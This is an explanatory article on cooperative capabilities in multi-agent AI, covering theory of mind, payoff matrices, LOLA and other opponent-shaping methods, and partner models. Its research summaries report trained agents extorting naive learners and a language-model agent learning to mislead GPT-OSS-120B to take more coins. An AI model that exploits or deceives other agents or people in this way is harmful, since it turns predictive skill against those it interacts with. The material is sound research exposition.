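# Cooperative capabilities in multi-agent AI: predicting other agents and acting on their preferences

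## What cooperative capability means

Cooperative capabilities are abilities that let agents reach jointly better results when the outcome depends on what several of them do. An agent here is anything that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and pursues a goal, such as a trained program, a language model that uses software tools, or a person. Two self-driving cars meeting at a narrow bridge need these capabilities, as do a person and a robot working in the same kitchen, or two programs negotiating for rival companies.

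The study of these abilities in machines is called Cooperative AI, and most of its vocabulary comes from one position paper, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020). The paper describes the field as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. It distinguishes the field from AI alignment, which tries to give a machine the preferences that its human principal intends. Cooperative AI takes the agents' preferences as given and studies how agents who want different things can still do well together.

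Researchers have not settled on a formal definition of a cooperative agent. *Cooperative Agents*, a curriculum unit from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds work in the field, acknowledges this and suggests that part of the difficulty is that most people would choose an AI assistant that gets them good deals over one that always puts the common good first. One response is to define a cooperative agent by its results. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) extends a well-known definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, to include a wide range of co-players. It then measures agents in situations where they do well if and only if they take the opportunities for mutual gain that arise. A developer whose agent scores badly also needs to know which ability is missing, and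 a list of abilities is a more useful starting point for that.

### The four capabilities

Dafoe and colleagues list four cooperative capabilities: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They illustrate them with traffic. A self-driving car needs understanding to judge whether a pedestrian walking with a phone has noticed it. It needs communication to read a police officer's wave, or to tell the drivers behind that it is waiting for a parking space. Commitment matters when one car wants to cross several lanes and another would make room, but only if the first will keep moving rather than stay in the gap. Institutions are the rules and arrangements that drivers operate under, such as the convention about which side of the road to use, or congestion charges.

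Of the items on the list, understanding and communication are mostly skills of an individual agent. An institution belongs to a population, and a commitment often needs outside support, such as a contract or a reputation that the agent could lose. An engineer can therefore improve an agent's understanding by changing that agent, but can't create an institution, such as a congestion charge, by changing a single car.

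The other capabilities also depend on understanding. A promise helps cooperation only if the agent who hears it can work out what it implies about the speaker's later behaviour, and a traffic rule helps a driver only to the extent that the driver expects others to follow it.

### What counts as understanding

Dafoe and colleagues define an agent as having understanding when it adequately takes into account predictions of the consequences of actions, predictions of another agent's behaviour, or the factors that contribute to that behaviour, such as the other agent's beliefs and preferences. Understanding is only one of four cooperative capabilities, so assessing whether an agent can cooperate in general requires looking at the other three too.

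The definition of understanding joins its parts with "or", so an agent that foresees the effects of its own moves meets it to that extent, even if it doesn't represent any other agent. Looser restatements tend to drop the "or". *Cooperative AI*, an introductory post by a member of the Foundation's staff, lists consequences, behaviour, and beliefs and preferences, and links them with "and". A program that has learned to work smoothly with others without representing their beliefs can have understanding under the original definition, but not under the post's wording.

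Dafoe and colleagues explicitly include predictions that an agent makes only implicitly. Their example is tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated encounters in which an agent cooperates at first and then copies whatever the other agent did last. It suits encounters with an agent that returns favours, stops defecting when defection leaves it worse off, and sometimes makes mistakes worth forgiving. A game theorist might choose tit-for-tat by reasoning from these facts. Natural selection, or a learning algorithm that simply keeps what received more reward, might produce the same strategy without reasoning, and the behaviour would fit the same facts. Dafoe and colleagues count both cases as understanding, although they acknowledge that the word suggests deliberate reasoning.

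This definition is sensible because it leaves open whether a cooperating agent needs an explicit model of other minds. But if an agent understands its partner in this sense, we can't infer that it contains a model someone could inspect, or that it will cope with a different partner. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that agents may not need such a model to sustain an existing pattern of cooperation, since experience can be enough, as with a sports team that trains until it moves as one. Moving to a new and better pattern is harder because nobody has experienced it yet, and it may require reasoning about how the others would respond.

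In the definition, "takes into account" refers to what the agent does with a prediction. A system that correctly states what another agent believes but acts as if it did not know does not meet the definition. Researchers call the ability to state such beliefs literal theory of mind and the ability to act on that knowledge functional theory of mind. The definition sets no threshold for "adequately". A natural standard is that a prediction is good enough if a better one would not change what the agent does.

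### Two ways to take preferences into account

Taking someone's preferences into account can mean using them to predict what that person will do, or giving them weight in deciding what to do. A chess player does the first when she uses her opponent's desire to win to guess the next move. A host does the second when he cooks something other than fish because a guest dislikes it.

The definition of understanding requires only what the chess player does. It includes preferences as causes of behaviour, and Dafoe and colleagues later describe them as information that an agent may need in order to predict. The two senses are still easy to confuse, because in the same paper they explain the purpose of Cooperative AI by referring to several principals whose preferences "should be taken into account", where they plainly mean taken into account as the host does.

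Later work separates the two more firmly. Cecilia Tilli's list in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* puts theory of mind, which includes the ability to model what others want, under modelling oneself and others. It puts altruism, the readiness to benefit others at a cost to oneself, under motivational drivers. An agent could score high on either and low on the other. For example, a con artist reads people well but has no wish to help them, while a devoted but clumsy helper misreads what they want.

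### Theory of mind

Psychologists call the part of understanding that concerns mental states "theory of mind", a term they used long before anyone applied it to machines. Premack and Woodruff (1978) asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, which they defined as attributing mental states, such as purposes, knowledge, beliefs, doubts and likings, to oneself and others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe these states directly and because attributing them can help predict behaviour.

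The subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched thirty-second videos of a man in a cage struggling to reach some bananas, then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the man stepping onto a box. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials. All three errors were on one problem, in which the man had to take cement blocks out of a box.

Another experiment bears on the difference between the chess player and the host. Premack and Woodruff filmed the same problems with Keith, Sarah's favourite trainer, and with a man they called Bill, for whom she had shown no affection. This time the photographs showed either a good outcome or a bad one, such as the man falling over the box. Sarah chose the good outcome in all eight trials for Keith and in two of eight for Bill. When the experimenters controlled for how much she liked the pictures, she still chose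 a bad outcome for Bill in ten of twelve trials, and nine of those ten fitted the problem on the screen. She may have thought Bill incompetent, which the experimenters considered less likely but could not rule out, and the evidence comes from one animal in a few dozen trials. But if she was choosing what she would like to see happen, she understood what both men were trying to do and wanted only Keith to succeed.

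Correct prediction does not by itself show a theory of mind. Bloom and German (2000) repeat the philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1978 argument for this. Someone who knows there is chocolate in a basket may expect a hungry person to look there just because the chocolate is there, without considering what that person believes. To test whether a prediction is based on the other person's beliefs or only on the facts, an experimenter needs a case in which those beliefs are false.

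The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the usual form of the false-belief test. Jill puts a toy in a drawer and leaves the room, and while she is away someone moves the toy to a cupboard. Children are then asked where she will look for it. Younger children consistently say the cupboard, where the toy is. Older children say the drawer, and the change typically comes in the preschool years in every culture researchers have studied. Apes and monkeys, according to the encyclopedia, understand what others want and whether they know something, but it is doubtful that they understand false beliefs. Dafoe and colleagues take the term "theory of mind" from this line of research, by way of *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985), which used a puppet version of the test to study whether autistic children attribute beliefs to other people.

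The term has stayed looser for machines. In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) complains that researchers have built one partial model after another without first defining what they were building, and proposes a formal definition. The paper also draws on an old dispute in psychology about how people understand others. According to theory-theory, they form hypotheses and test them against experience, much as scientists do. According to simulation theory, they ask what they themselves would do in the other's place, with the other's beliefs and desires. Simulation takes little extra work because the agent already has its own decision process to run, but it relies on the other agent's mind working in much the same way. Cuzzolin proposes that a machine use both, starting from a simulation of itself when it knows nothing about another agent, then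 revising its model as evidence comes in.

### Policies, payoffs and best responses

The idea of a mental state comes from psychology, but we need a few terms from game theory and machine learning to describe what an agent should do with its knowledge of mental states. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it has observed so far. A reward, or payoff, is a number that measures how well an outcome serves the agent. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, and each adjusts its policy to raise its own reward.

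An agent's best response is the policy that earns it the most, given the other agents' policies. The Cooperative AI Foundation teaches this with two friends who want to go to a concert together. If both go to hear Bach, the friend who prefers Bach gets 2 and the other, who prefers Stravinsky, gets 1. If both go to Stravinsky, the payoffs are reversed, and if they split up, both get 0. If the Stravinsky lover decides by tossing a coin, the Bach lover earns 1 on average by going to Bach and 0.5 by going to Stravinsky, so the best response is Bach. If the Stravinsky lover always goes to Stravinsky, the Bach lover earns nothing by going to Bach, so the best response is Stravinsky. Prediction is valuable because the best policy depends on what the other friend will do.

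A set of policies is a Nash equilibrium when each agent's policy is a best response to the others' policies. The two friends are in equilibrium if both go to Bach or both go to Stravinsky. Dafoe and colleagues observe that understanding is built into this concept. Each agent in an equilibrium behaves as if it had predicted the others correctly, even if it made no prediction.

The friends both want company but disagree about the music, so they are in a mixed-motive setting, where agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Such settings lie between two extremes. One is pure common interest, where whatever raises one agent's payoff also raises the others', as when agents share the same reward. The other is pure conflict, as in chess, where the players have nothing to cooperate about. There are 144 distinct games for two players with two actions each, counting only differences in how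 the players rank the outcomes, and Dafoe and colleagues point out that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Yet many of the best-known successes in multi-agent research up to 2020 came in chess, Go, StarCraft and two-player poker, which are games of pure conflict.

### A game that understanding can solve

Dafoe and colleagues use a one-sided assurance game to isolate what understanding contributes. Two researchers, Row and Column, each choose to work on problem C or problem D. Row is happy with either problem as long as they work together. Column wants to work on C, preferably with Row. In each cell, the first number is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

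| | Column chooses C | Column chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| Row chooses C | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| Row chooses D | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

Suppose first that Row knows its own payoffs but not Column's. Let p be the probability Row assigns to Column choosing C. If Row chooses C, it expects a payoff of p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−0.1) = 1.1p − 0.1. If it chooses D, it expects p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p. C is therefore better when 2.1p > 1.1, or when p is above 11/21 (about 0.52).

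If Row has no idea what Column wants, it might estimate p at 0.5. Its expected payoff is then 0.45 from C and 0.5 from D, so it chooses D. Column chooses C, so Row gets 0 and Column gets 0.5, when both could have had 1. Both acted reasonably and their interests hardly conflict, but they did badly because Row's estimate was slightly too low.

Suppose Row now learns Column's payoffs. If Row chooses C, Column gets 1 from C and 0 from D. If Row chooses D, Column gets 0.5 from C and 0 from D. Column does better with C in either case, so if Row also expects Column to act on its preferences, p rises to 1 and Row chooses C. Row only needs to know the order of Column's preferences, not the exact payoffs. C remains the better choice for Row even if Column sometimes picks D by mistake, as long as this happens less than 10 times in 21.

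Row could have reached the same choice from a record of Column's past behaviour. If Column had chosen C nine times out of ten, Row could have put p well above the threshold without any theory of why Column does so. This is why the definition of understanding uses "or", since knowledge of behaviour and knowledge of preferences can each settle the choice. Row was never trying to increase Column's payoffs. Row used them as evidence of what Column would do, as the chess player does, and both researchers ended up better off.

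### Games that it cannot solve alone

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters get 1 each if both hunt stag. A hunter who goes after hare gets 0 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets −1.2. Hunting stag is therefore worthwhile only if the other hunter will do so with a probability above 6/11, about 0.55. Each hunter can know the other's payoffs perfectly and still not know what to do, because each one's choice depends on what they expect the other to do. Dafoe and colleagues use the game to show what communication adds. If one hunter says "stag" and the other believes it, the listener's best response is to hunt stag, which gives the speaker a reason to do as announced.

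Talking helps less in Chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. If both swerve, each gets 1, and if neither does, both get 0. Each driver wants to convince the other that it won't swerve, so either may pretend not to hear what the other says. If one driver can visibly bind itself to going straight, the other gets 0.5 by swerving and 0 by going straight, so it swerves. This avoids a crash but gives the driver who committed the larger payoff.

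The Prisoner's Dilemma is the best-known case, and its payoffs are worth having at hand.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| Row defects | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Row gains 0.5 by defecting whatever Column does: it gets 1.5 instead of 1 if Column cooperates, and 0 instead of −0.5 if Column defects. Column is in the same position, so both defect and get 0, although mutual cooperation would have given each of them 1. Better understanding cannot help in a single round, because even a perfect forecast of Column's move would not change Row's best response. Dafoe and colleagues describe how commitments and institutions could help. If Column can bind itself to cooperate exactly when Row does, Row gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. If an institution makes the two play repeatedly with no fixed end, tit-for-tat and similar strategies can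 sustain cooperation.

Researchers often use Overcooked-AI to study partners who share one reward and must coordinate over many steps. Carroll, Shah and colleagues adapted it from a popular video game in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup, put it in a dish and serve it for a shared reward of 20. They can fail by getting in each other's way or by dividing the work badly. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) still reports results on the original five kitchens.

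### Capability and propensity

The Prisoner's Dilemma separates an agent's capabilities from its propensities. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, a call for research proposals, defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. Tilli gives the example of an agent that may be able to deceive but seldom does. The Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* counts spite, vengefulness and attachment to a particular idea of fairness as propensities. Some propensities can either help or hinder cooperation. For example, a readiness to punish may deter defectors or start a feud.

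Using another agent's preferences to predict its behavior is a capability, while giving those preferences weight in decisions is a propensity. Still, an agent that cannot work out what others want will struggle to act on it. An agent that predicts others well can also use that skill to deceive them, as the Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledges.

A propensity to cooperate also differs from unconditional kindness. An agent that cooperates in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma loses 0.5 each time it meets a defector, and the defector gains 1.5. The Cooperative AI Foundation doubts that anyone would deploy such an agent in most real settings, and looks for propensities that lead to mutual benefit even when exploiters are present.

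Observers see only an agent's behaviour, and the same behaviour can have different causes. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) divides the causes of cooperation into how much agents want to cooperate and how far they have the means to do so, such as a message channel or a reputation system. It gives the example of an agent that cooperates with a copy of itself. If the agent cooperates because the two share a goal, it should stop once their rewards diverge, whereas an agent that cares about its group for the group's own sake should continue. An experiment in which the rewards agree cannot distinguish between these motives.

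A lack of skill can also look like goodwill. Cooperative AI Foundation researcher Tilli warns that a language model may cooperate in a test because it is poor at pursuing any goal, and that the result could falsely reassure testers. Lack of skill can just as easily be mistaken for ill will. In the assurance game, a Row that puts p at one half chooses D and looks uncooperative. Row only needs a better estimate of what Column will do, so changing its motives would be the wrong fix.

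## Predicting the consequences of one's own actions when others respond

In the assurance game, Row had to predict Column's choice in a single round, and nothing Row did could affect that choice. When agents meet repeatedly, each one's actions influence what the others do later, so an agent that predicts only the immediate effects of its actions can miss the largest ones. If a driver cuts in today, other drivers may not make room tomorrow. If one company's pricing program undercuts a rival's, the rival's program may learn to undercut it in return.

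### Why single-agent learning breaks down

Standard reinforcement learning assumes a stationary environment, in which the probabilities of an action's results in a given situation don't change over time. An agent can then estimate how good an action is by trying it many times and averaging the results. Other learners break this assumption because they change their policies as they gain experience. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that a change in one agent's strategy changes which strategies are best for the others.

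When other agents change, an agent's experience goes out of date. The agent's own actions partly cause these changes, but ordinary training does not account for this influence.

Other agents can respond to an action in two ways. An agent with a fixed policy may react to the latest move, as tit-for-tat does when it answers defection with defection. A learning agent may also change its policy. A patient learner can discover the first kind of response by trial and error, as long as the other agent's policy stays fixed. The second kind is harder to discover because it happens over many encounters.

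### What cooperation is worth against tit-for-tat

Suppose an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly against tit-for-tat, with the payoffs given earlier. The agent multiplies each payoff by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every round it waits. A high γ means the agent cares about the future, or that the game is likely to continue.

| Policy against tit-for-tat | Payoffs by round | Discounted total | Total at γ = 0.9 |
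|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 1 / (1 − γ) | 10 |
| Always defect | 1.5, 0, 0, 0, … | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Alternate, defecting first | 1.5, −0.5, 1.5, −0.5, … | (1.5 − 0.5γ) / (1 − γ²) | about 5.5 |

No other policy beats the best of these three. All three are worth 1.5 when γ is 1/3, and above that always cooperating is best. An agent that defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains 0.5 now but loses 1.5 in the next round, when it gets −0.5 instead of 1. The loss outweighs the gain if 1.5γ is more than 0.5, which means γ is above 1/3. An agent that counts only the current round compares 1.5 with 1 and defects, whatever γ is.

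*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas and found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gave too much weight to immediate payoffs. Several of them reciprocated more after a brief reminder to maximise the total over all rounds, which suggests that they could consider the other player's later responses but did not do so by default. The reasoning models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

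Two tit-for-tat agents earn the full 10 each, even though the rule predicts others' responses only implicitly. But tit-for-tat can't adjust when the facts change. It keeps cooperating with a reciprocating agent even if γ falls below 1/3, and it never takes the extra 0.5 per round available from an agent that cooperates unconditionally.

Few agents copy each other exactly, so it helps to measure how strongly they reciprocate. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, define an agent's degree of reciprocity, r, as how much more likely it is to cooperate after the other agent has cooperated than after it has defected. Tit-for-tat has an r of 1, and an agent that ignores the past has an r of 0. If cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by c and raises the other agent's by b, each act of cooperation brings back r × b on average, where r is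 the other agent's reciprocity. Cooperating therefore increases the agent's payoff in the long run when r is above c/b. In the game above, c is 0.5 and b is 1.5, so the threshold is again 1/3. With discounting, γ × r has to exceed 1/3, so an agent with a γ of 0.9 should cooperate with anyone whose reciprocity is above about 0.37.

### Independent learning

The simplest approach is to have each agent learn as if the other agent's policy will stay as it is now. An independent or "naive" learner adjusts its own policy in whatever direction would raise its return under that assumption, so it needs no information about how the other agent learns.

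Naive learners, which ignore how their actions affect what other agents learn, usually end up defecting in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of them in a version that gives each agent −1 per round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Over 50 runs, the agents averaged −1.98. Randomly initialised policies don't reciprocate much on average, so each agent gets more reward by defecting, and both learn to defect.

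Language models can also learn to be greedy, even though they begin with cooperative habits from their earlier training. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from several families, each on its own reward, in a disguised Prisoner's Dilemma and two bargaining games, and all of them became greedy. In one of the bargaining games, the agents can tell each other how much they value some coins before each proposes a split. The trained agents reported their values honestly and then claimed all the coins.

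Independent learning can also lead to cooperation. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 selfish learners that each played all the others and adjusted their strategies without foresight. When all of them learned at the same rate, the population ended in permanent defection. When their learning rates varied enough, it settled on generous tit-for-tat, which returns cooperation and forgives some defections. The slow learners were still reciprocating strongly when the rest of the population had stopped forgiving defection, and this made cooperation advantageous again. A developer training only two agents can't count on this result, because it depends on a population with varied learning rates.

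### Anticipating the other agent's next update

Foerster and colleagues proposed learning with opponent-learning awareness, or LOLA, to account for the other agent's learning. A LOLA agent maximises the return it expects after the other agent has taken one more learning step. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, such as the probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome. Let V₁ and V₂ be their expected returns. Agent 1 then updates its policy as follows:

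change in θ₁ = δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The symbol ∇₁ means the rate of change as agent 1's policy varies, ∇₂ means the same for agent 2, and ᵀ marks the transpose needed to multiply the two quantities. The formula has these parts:

- δ ∇₁V₁ is the naive learner's update. It moves agent 1 towards a higher return with agent 2 held fixed, and δ is the step size.
- ∇₂V₁ is how agent 1's return would change if agent 2's policy changed. It describes what agent 1 would like agent 2 to learn.
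- ∇₁∇₂V₂ is how a change in agent 1's policy would alter the direction in which agent 2 learns.
- η is the size of the learning step that agent 1 expects agent 2 to take.

Agent 1 can use the product of the last three factors to work out how to change its own behaviour so that agent 2 learns something useful to agent 1. Researchers call this opponent shaping, even when the agents are not opponents.

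A small example shows why the extra term matters. Suppose agent 2 cooperates with probability y regardless of the past, while agent 1 cooperates with probability r after agent 2 cooperates and never cooperates after agent 2 defects. In a long game without discounting, the average payoffs per round are V₁ = 1.5y − 0.5ry and V₂ = 1.5ry − 0.5y. Let r = 0.2 and y = 0.5.

For a naive agent 1, ∇₁V₁ is −0.5y, or −0.25. With y fixed, reciprocating only reduces its payoff, so it lowers r. For agent 2, ∇₂V₂ is 1.5r − 0.5, or −0.2, so it lowers y, and both agents drift towards defection.

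For a LOLA agent, ∇₂V₁ is 1.5 − 0.5r, or 1.4, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ is 1.5. Their product is 2.1, so the whole update is δ(−0.25 + 2.1η). If η is above about 0.12, the update is positive and agent 1 raises r. Once r passes 1/3, agent 2 gets a higher payoff by cooperating more, and it learns to do so even though it is a naive learner.

In the experiments by Foerster and colleagues, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, close to full cooperation, and learned tit-for-tat in 81% of runs. They also did well in the Coin Game, where two agents move around a grid and earn a point for any coin, but an agent loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour.

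LOLA assumes that the other agent is a naive learner and that its step size, payoffs and policy parameters are known. Foerster and colleagues relaxed the need to know the policy parameters by estimating them from the other agent's behaviour. In the Coin Game, the share of collected coins that matched the collecting agent's own colour then fell to around 60%.

LOLA assumes that the other agent is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes their behaviour as "arrogant" because each acts as if it can shape the other without having to adapt in turn. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) likewise attributes failures of LOLA to each agent acting as if the other will give way.

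LOLA also requires too much computation for language models, because the amount grows with the square of the number of parameters. Piche and colleagues therefore used a later method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's average result in that situation. The method multiplies the other agent's current advantage by a discounted sum of the agent's own past advantages, and adds the result to the usual training signal. Training therefore reinforces actions that help the other agent if the agent has been doing well, and discourages them if it has been doing badly. The method assumes that the other agent tends to choose actions with higher long-run value, and it needs the other agent's advantages during training but not afterwards.

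### Learning over many updates

LOLA looks only one update ahead, but an agent may need to give up reward for a long time before it benefits from the other agent's learning. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) handles this with a "meta-game", in which each step is a whole episode of the original game. At each step, the shaping agent chooses a policy for the next episode and receives that episode's return as its reward. The other agent learns between episodes. By maximising its total reward over many episodes, the shaping agent discovers how its behaviour affects the other agent's learning.

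This method, M-FOS, doesn't require a formula for the other agent's learning rule. But the shaping agent has to train against learning agents over many of their updates, and the strategy it finds may not work on agents that learn differently.

How an opponent-shaping agent behaves also depends on which agents it trains with. According to *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), M-FOS agents trained against naive learners often exploit them, while two M-FOS agents trained to shape each other learn to reciprocate.

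The example above shows why agent 1 benefits from exploiting agent 2. If agent 1 sets r at 0.6, agent 2 still does best by always cooperating, but it earns only 0.4 per round while agent 1 earns 1.2. If agent 1 reciprocated fully, each would earn 1. Agent 1 therefore prefers to reciprocate just enough to make cooperation worthwhile for agent 2, and keep most of the gains.

Game theorists call this extortion. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* describes Press and Dyson's discovery that a player can enforce a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs using a strategy based only on the previous round. Here, agent 1 gets three times what agent 2 gets, however often agent 2 cooperates. Extortion works on agents that adapt, because they learn to accept the best deal available. An agent that always defects can't be extorted, but it can't gain from cooperation either. *AI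 Finds A Way* reports that M-FOS agents rediscovered this kind of strategy on their own.

### Cooperation from training with varied co-players

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) offers an explanation of how selfish agents come to cooperate when they take each other's learning into account. An agent that can shape others learns to extort naive learners. When two such agents meet, each pushes the other to cooperate more, and both end up cooperating. The method still needs some agents to learn more slowly than others and observe the faster learners' updates.

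*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this separation by using sequence models, which are neural networks that process a history of events in order. Such a model can adapt to another agent during an episode by using the events so far, without changing its parameters, which is called in-context learning. The same model also learns between episodes by updating its parameters, so it can be both a fast and a slow learner.

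The agents played a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent got 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator got −1. Each learning agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and the other half against a fixed strategy. That strategy was defined by five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced, so they had to infer it from the opponent's behaviour.

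Weis and colleagues trained agents with two algorithms. A2C, a standard method, reinforces actions that lead to better results than expected. Predictive Policy Improvement trains a model to predict upcoming actions, observations and rewards, then uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead and favour actions that lead to higher returns. Agents trained with either algorithm learned to cooperate with each other.

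Two further experiments removed parts of the setup, and in both the agents ended in mutual defection:

- The first told each agent at the start of an episode whether it faced another learner or a fixed strategy, and in the latter case exactly which strategy.
- The second removed the fixed strategies, so that the agents trained only against other learners.

The first result is more surprising, because better information made the outcome worse. A likely explanation is that an agent that knows it faces another learner can defect against it and adapt only to fixed strategies. Without that information, the agent has to adapt to every opponent, which lets other learners influence it. The second experiment is slightly harder to interpret for Predictive Policy Improvement, because Weis and colleagues also replaced the games used to pretrain the model with random actions. For A2C, only the opponents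 changed, and the A2C agents also defected.

Weis and colleagues then reproduced the proposed mechanism one step at a time:

1. They trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. It learned to identify each strategy and move to a best response within the episode.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by exploiting its tendency to adapt.
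3. They took two extorting agents and trained them against each other. Each shaped the other towards more cooperation within episodes, and training then reinforced the change until they cooperated.

With the earlier numbers, if both agents have a reciprocity of 0.6, each gains 1.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.4 from every additional act of cooperation. Both are trying to take more than an equal share, but each has also made cooperation worthwhile for the other.

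The evidence for this sequence is stronger for Predictive Policy Improvement than for A2C. In the third step, the A2C agents moved towards cooperation at first, but with some random seeds they later returned to defection. The A2C extorter earned about 1.25 per round, more than it would have earned from mutual cooperation, while the Predictive Policy Improvement extorter earned about 0.9.

### How far the result reaches

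Weis and colleagues suggest that their approach could scale to large language models, which already learn in context and train on varied data. This is plausible, but their experiments used small networks in a single two-player game with two actions. The game also had a fixed length, so an agent that works backwards from the last round has a reason to defect in every round.

One result from language models suggests that variety alone may not be enough. Piche and colleagues trained agents against a collection of the agents' earlier versions, and without the Advantage Alignment term, the agents still became greedy in every run. This shows that the kind of variety matters, but it doesn't refute Weis and colleagues, because earlier versions of one agent are probably much less varied than random strategies.

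With the term included, Piche and colleagues trained agents that reciprocated in games with more complex choices and free conversation. They also trained a new agent to maximise its own reward against a fixed opponent. It learned to mislead GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model running with low reasoning effort, and take more of the coins, but it learned to cooperate with the Advantage Alignment agent. The method isn't yet reliable. Two of eight training runs produced greedy agents, and all three attempts with a different model, Olmo 3, failed.

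Three other papers extend shaping. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, trained an agent to predict how the other agent would respond to each action it might take, and to switch between cooperative and defecting policies accordingly. The agent got standard learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have defected. All the tests had only two players, including those on a small version of Cleanup, a game about maintaining a shared resource. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the Advantage Alignment formula for more than two agents. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) presents a method meant to influence what other agents believe, and reports that it becomes sensitive to training details in games where players have hidden roles.

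A more basic concern is that the mechanism starts with exploitation. It leads to cooperation only if both agents can shape each other, and many real encounters will be less equal. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) describes training one small language model to shape another that was learning naively. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaping agent earned 3.96 per round and the other earned 0.10, whereas two naive learners would have earned 1 each. The exploited agent would have done better by always defecting.

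People can also be extorted. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments in which people played against computer programs that used extortionate strategies. When the games were long enough and the players knew they faced a computer, more than half of the programs ended up with a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them.

Shaping can also help both agents if the shaping agent's own reward favours that outcome. In the Stag Hunt, Garcia Segura and colleagues found that 90% of naive pairs settled on hunting hare, but a shaping agent consistently led the other to hunt stag. In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) used a third party that anticipated the players' learning and gave them extra rewards and penalties to raise their total payoff. The players learned to cooperate, and in some games they kept cooperating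 after the third party stopped intervening.

An agent's behavior toward agents that use the same learning rule may not show whether it shapes others for mutual benefit. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used meta-learning to find a learning rule, DUOS, that needs only an agent's own payoffs and what it observes during play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two DUOS agents cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds. Against a naive learner, DUOS cooperated in 16.4% of rounds by the end, while the naive learner cooperated in 92.9%.

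To check that DUOS was shaping the naive learner, Lee and colleagues replayed each run with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the first match. The naive learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so its earlier cooperation had depended on how DUOS's policy changed during the run, not just on the final policy. In the Coin Game, a variant of DUOS behaved like an ordinary learner and showed no sign of shaping. A developer who tested DUOS only against copies of itself would see almost perfect cooperation and miss its exploitation of the naive learner.

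## Predicting what another agent will do

Every method of shaping another agent depends on some expectation of how that agent behaves. A partner model is any representation of another agent, whether teammate or rival, that helps to predict it. The model is explicit if someone built or trained it for that purpose, and implicit if it arose from training on reward alone. It can be as simple as a tally of past moves or as complex as a second neural network. Even a simple model takes some effort, so it makes sense to ask first how useful a perfect one would be.

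### When a partner model is worth having

A model of its partner can raise an agent's payoff only if the agent's best response depends on who the partner is. It does in the assurance game, but not in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose Row meets two kinds of Column equally often, one that always chooses C and one that always chooses D.

| Row's policy | Payoff if Column chooses C | Payoff if Column chooses D | Average |
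|---|---|---|---|
| Always C | 1 | −0.1 | 0.45 |
| Always D | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Match Column | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Row earns 0.5 per round from the best uninformed choice and 1 from an informed one, so a perfect model of Column adds 0.5 per round. It adds much less when one kind of Column is rare. If 95% of Columns choose C, Row earns 0.945 by always choosing C, and a perfect model adds 0.055.

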